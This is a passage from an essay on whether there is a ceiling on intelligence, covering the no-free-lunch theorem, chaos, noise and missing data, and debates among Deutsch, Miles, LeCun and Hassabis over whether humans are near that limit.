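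That average treats all rules as equally likely, and almost none of them contain any pattern. With 20 switches, there are about a million settings and therefore about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. In our world, most objects stay where they are, neighbouring towns have similar weather, and the laws of physics don't change overnight. A learner that favours such patterns can do much better than chance. Guerzhoy follows the philosopher David Hume in treating the existence of these patterns as a fact about our universe that logic alone can't guarantee.

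People depend on this fact as much as machines do, so the theorem gives people no advantage over machines. It means that no learner can be best at everything in every possible world. A machine can still be better than people in this world if its built-in tendencies suit the problem better than theirs.

### Noise, chaos and missing facts

In some tasks, even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and each toss is independent, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. In experiments like this, people often guess heads on about 60% of the tosses, so they are right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the time. A machine could beat them by at most eight percentage points, however intelligent it was.

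Chaotic systems are unpredictable because small errors in measuring them grow quickly. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the simulated weather soon became completely different from the first run. In the simplest kind of chaos, errors double at regular intervals. If they double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend the forecast by about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in precision adds less than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, though this estimate comes from models and hasn't been proved. Today's forecasts are useful for about ten days, so a perfect forecaster might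 gain only a few more.

A machine also can't calculate facts that are missing from its data. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 70 of them report back, and 49 of those have recovered. The recovery rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 49%, if none of the other 30 recovered, to 79%, if all of them did. A superintelligence might have good reasons to think some values in this range are more likely than others, but to be certain it would have to find out whether those 30 patients recovered.

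Intelligence can reduce the need for experiments but not eliminate it. If one of 1,000 parts is faulty, testing the parts one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If one test can check any group of parts, testing half the remaining parts each time finds the fault in at most ten tests. No strategy can guarantee finding it in fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A superintelligence could therefore do no better here than a person who knows the halving method.

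Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time or money. Finding out how many patients survive for five years takes five years, unless an earlier sign predicts survival reliably. Dettmers gives the example of particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have ruled out many theories without revealing what dark matter is. A better theorist might suggest a cheaper experiment, but running it would still take time and money.

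### Tasks with a best possible score

Some games have a known best result. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007, after 18 years of computing, that draughts ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. No future machine can beat a perfect player. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years, so he was already close to the maximum. A player can still improve against imperfect opponents, because when several moves preserve the draw, a better player can choose the one most likely to confuse the opponent.

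Most tests also have a maximum score. Once several models score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the test can no longer show which of them is best or how much better any of them could become.

### Which limits people share

Most of these limits apply to people and machines alike. Brains obey the laws of physics, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them too. People can't predict random events or know the results of experiments nobody has done. As far as anyone knows, they can't solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems either. People also can't solve uncomputable problems if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, which Lucas and Penrose deny.

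Limits on chips, memory and data-centre power apply only to machines. They may slow progress or make it more expensive, but they depend on current technology, and the largest clusters may already do more computing than a brain. Lucas and Penrose proposed a limit that would also apply only to machines, as did van Rooij and colleagues, but neither argument succeeds.

Limits that apply to both people and machines can't keep people ahead, but they can keep a machine's lead small. A perfect machine could hardly have played draughts better than Marion Tinsley, and it would do no better on average at predicting fair coin tosses than a person who always guessed heads.

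## The case that humans are already near the ceiling

Some writers think humans are about as close to the limit of general thinking ability as the champion Marion Tinsley was to perfect play at draughts. On this view, a machine might think faster and remember more, but it could never understand anything that people can't.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper did before. If they lack something that more speed or memory couldn't supply, part of the world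 has no explanation we could ever follow. He considers that idea no better than belief in the supernatural.

Deutsch values good explanations because they have "reach", meaning they apply to situations unlike any that people have observed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), gives the example of the Sun suddenly disappearing. Nobody has seen this happen, but anyone who understands gravity can work out that the Earth would fly off in a nearly straight line. Aaronson notes that a standard mathematical theory of learning doesn't model this ability, because it assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

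According to the interview series Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch believes that the universe is comprehensible but that nobody can ever understand it fully. He also accepts that machines could equal people. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he argues that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he regards such a machine as another universal explainer, not a higher kind of mind, and he and Siskin write in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* that "AGIs are people".

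### What universality leaves out

The argument about pencil and paper goes back to Turing. In 1936 he modelled his imaginary computing machine on a clerk who follows rules and reads or writes one symbol at a time. One such machine can run any program, so a patient person with enough paper can too. In that sense, people can calculate anything a computer can.

This doesn't account for how long the calculation takes. A person who did one operation every ten seconds would need more than 300 million years to match one second of an H100 chip's work.

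Suppose a proof takes one mind a day to find and another a thousand years. Both can find it in principle. But if the slower mind is a person with a 40-year career, many people will have to work on the proof in turn, and each must first learn what the earlier ones did. Say this takes a year for each predecessor. The first person then does 40 years of new work, the second 39, and so on, until the 41st spends a whole career reading. Together they complete only 820 of the thousand years of work needed, so they never find the proof.

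Real researchers do better than this because they condense their results and work in parallel. A thousand people could finish in a year if the work could be split into independent parts. Some work can't be, because it depends on seeing how distant parts fit together, and people can't hold many of them in mind at once. Notes can store the rest, but somebody still has to realise which notes belong together. Ten thousand notes form about 50 million pairs, and a person comparing one pair a minute for eight hours a day would need 285 years to check them all.

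Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. A comment on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online summary of Deutsch's views, makes this objection. The commenter could have learned the basic steps of logic in kindergarten and then performed any computation without knowing what it was for. The chip in a cheap calculator may be universal in the same sense.

Deutsch would agree that a mind's program matters as well as its hardware. But then neither the universality of computation nor his reply to Rees shows that people can explain everything. He overlooks the possibility that another mind could find an explanation of some part of the world that people would never have enough time to follow.

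### Between a honeybee and the best possible mind

A pseudonymous essayist on an online forum defends a more modest version of the case. The essayist suspects that the typical person is closer to an optimal bounded mind than to a honeybee. Such a mind makes the best possible use of limited time, memory and energy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a similar idea bounded optimality, and in *Humans* the psychologist Tom Griffiths relates Russell's idea to his own work on how people think.

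One essayist argues that evolution crossed a threshold somewhere between bees and people. People became universal learners, able to use language and mathematics to learn anything any mind can learn, and no further such threshold lies ahead. On this view, a superintelligence would resemble a very clever person with more speed, memory and attention. The essayist expects these advantages to help less than they seem to, because many valuable problems get exponentially harder as they grow. In the discussion that followed, however, the essayist conceded that a mind able to follow many trains of thought at once might have a huge qualitative advantage.

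Whether people are closer to the bee or to the optimal mind depends on how you measure the distance. If only new kinds of ability count, people are closer to the optimal mind, because they have no further kinds to gain. Computing power may give a different answer. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, or 86,000 times as many. The largest cluster of chips planned for 2026 could perform a million times as many operations a second as Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. On that crude scale, people are closer to the bee than to a machine that companies already plan to build. Neither measure is obviously right, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much more a better mind could achieve.

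### Language as a one-off threshold

James Miles defends a biological version of the threshold in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He starts from the biologist John Maynard Smith's list of eight major transitions in evolution, which are changes in how living things store and pass on information. The eighth is language. On this view, human intelligence resulted from a rare break with what came before and is not just a point further along the scale that chimpanzees are on.

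Miles describes two ceilings on intelligence. The first applies to animals without language. Clever animals cheat one another too well to live together in large numbers, and chimpanzees rarely form groups of more than a hundred. This keeps their intelligence low. Once brains were complex enough for shared ideas, people could cooperate in groups of thousands or more, held together by culture instead of genes. Miles argues that people then reached the second ceiling, because natural selection had nothing left to act on and stopped making them more intelligent. He concludes that no naturally evolved beings anywhere could be more intelligent than we are.

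The claim that selection stopped is doubtful. Culture changes which genes are useful but doesn't prevent some people from having more children than others. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread after people began keeping cattle.

Even if Miles is right, his second ceiling marks where evolution stopped, which need not be close to the best possible mind. If selection for intelligence ended as soon as brains could support a culture, people may have roughly the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires, which would suggest that much greater intelligence is possible. Miles doesn't apply his ceiling to machines. He worries that an AGI developed through something like natural selection would probably lack compassion.

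### Differences among people and between eras

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why people differ so much in what they can explain if every healthy person is a universal explainer. He cited an American literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of adults were at the lowest level, and said that these adults couldn't add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that such differences lie in people's software, meaning their ideas and knowledge, not in their hardware.

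The survey is weak evidence against Deutsch, because about a quarter of the adults at the lowest level were immigrants, many of whom may have still been learning English, and about a fifth had trouble seeing print. Differences between eras support him. Brains have probably changed little in the last few thousand years, yet nobody in 1600 knew calculus, and a student today can learn it in a few months.

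However, people with the same schooling differ a great deal in ability. Working memory training mostly improves performance on the trained tasks, which suggests that part of the difference is hard to change. Ability also seems to vary gradually. If universality is all or nothing, there should be a line between people who have it and people who don't, but nobody has found one.

This dispute matters less for machines than it may appear to. If Deutsch is right that software makes nearly all the difference, a machine could still have much better software than people do. If it were as far ahead of today's physicists as they are ahead of those of 1600, people might be able to learn everything it knew, but it could have learned more by the time they finished.

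### Whether people are general at all

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, disputes this case. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

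In an earlier interview on the AI Podcast, Yann LeCun imagined a device that scrambles the signals in the optic nerve, so that neighbouring points in a scene no longer reach neighbouring parts of the brain. The signals would still carry the same information, but LeCun thinks that even someone fitted with the device in infancy would never learn to see normally, because the brain is wired for input in which neighbouring points belong together.

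He also argues that brains can represent only a tiny share of all possible rules. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2ⁿ) rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, and specifying one takes 2ⁿ bits. For 47 inputs, that is about 140 trillion bits. A brain that stored one bit in each of its 100 trillion connections couldn't hold most of these rules, and the optic nerve, with about a million fibres, carries far more than 47 inputs. This is a good argument that people are not universal, but no machine could hold most of the rules for a million inputs either.

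Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain and the large models behind current AI can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

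LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is universal in Hassabis's sense, limits on time, memory and attention mean it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They would judge AI by how quickly it learns useful new tasks, including tasks that people can't do. They also expect specialists to beat generalists, because unrelated tasks compete for a system's capacity. The record so far is mixed. Stockfish plays chess far better than any language model, but general-purpose models have overtaken programs built specifically for ARC's grid puzzles.

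Their case against generality rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learner can be best at everything. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show how much generality the theorem still allows. They imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule for turning any number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Each day's test uses one number, and a creature survives only if its rule returns that number unchanged. The first three tests use 4, 8 and 11.

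If every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures will pass a fourth test with a new number, because passing the first three tests doesn't make passing the fourth more likely. If simple rules were more common at the start, many more will pass, because "return the same number" is a simple rule. A learner that favours short programs can do nearly as well as any computable learner over a long enough run, though it may take a long time to catch up with a specialist. A mind could be general in this precise sense without being the best at everything, although the ideal version of this learner is uncomputable and nobody has shown that the brain resembles it.

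Hassabis may therefore be right that people are general, but this wouldn't put them near a ceiling, because a general learner can be slow. LeCun's position implies that machines could do much better than people at tasks evolution didn't prepare people for.

Other critics doubt that computation could reproduce human intelligence at all. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that such intelligence depends on more than computational architecture. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) calls AGI impossible and disputes the inference, which Deutsch relies on, that the mind is computable because physics is. Even if both are right, machines could surpass people at many tasks by working differently.

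### What each view predicts

These views make different predictions about situations that are new to people and machines alike:

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People are universal explainers (Deutsch) | People can come to understand wholly new kinds of situation | An explanation that machines use successfully but people can't learn |
| People are close to an optimal bounded mind (the forum essay) | Machines are faster, but people with notes and extra time catch up | People's success levels off far below the machines', however long they have |
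| People are specialists (LeCun) | People do well only where a situation resembles the world they evolved in | People learn just as quickly without the usual cues |
| People are general but finite (Hassabis) | People can learn almost any rule, some much more slowly than others | Simple rules that people can't learn even with ample time and data |

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had people play a simple video game in which they climbed ladders and avoided spikes. Most finished within a few minutes. When the researchers redrew the game to hide cues such as which things were objects and which looked alike, people took many times as long. Most of the changes affected a reinforcement learning program much less, though it needed millions of moves with or without the cues. So people's advantage in a new game came largely from expectations about how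 the world works, as LeCun would predict. But many people still finished without those cues, which fits Hassabis's view.

ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this dispute because its designers deliberately relied on core knowledge priors. It also can't test the forum essay's prediction, because its players had at most 30 minutes per game and many gave up sooner. A better test would give people an hour, a week or a month on the same new problems and measure whether their success kept rising.

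Deutsch's claim is the hardest to test. If nobody fully understood OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof after decades of trying, that would count somewhat against him, but he could say that people needed more time. He could also count any computer that helped them as a tool, like a pencil, but if every machine counts as a tool of human thought, no machine could surpass people, whatever it did.

He has made a riskier prediction about AI. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society* (2024) reports his view that progress in AI won't produce human-like creativity without a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people form and criticise explanations. His prediction is so far consistent with Xie's survey of OpenAI's manuscripts, which contains no new foundational theory.

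Hassabis has proposed an experiment that could prove Deutsch wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he suggested in February 2026 that researchers train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought the AI systems available then clearly couldn't. If a model built with today's methods succeeded, and no later physics had leaked into its training data, that would be strong evidence that AI can create new explanations without a philosophical breakthrough. Failure would be less informative, because almost none of the physicists alive in 1911 would have passed either.
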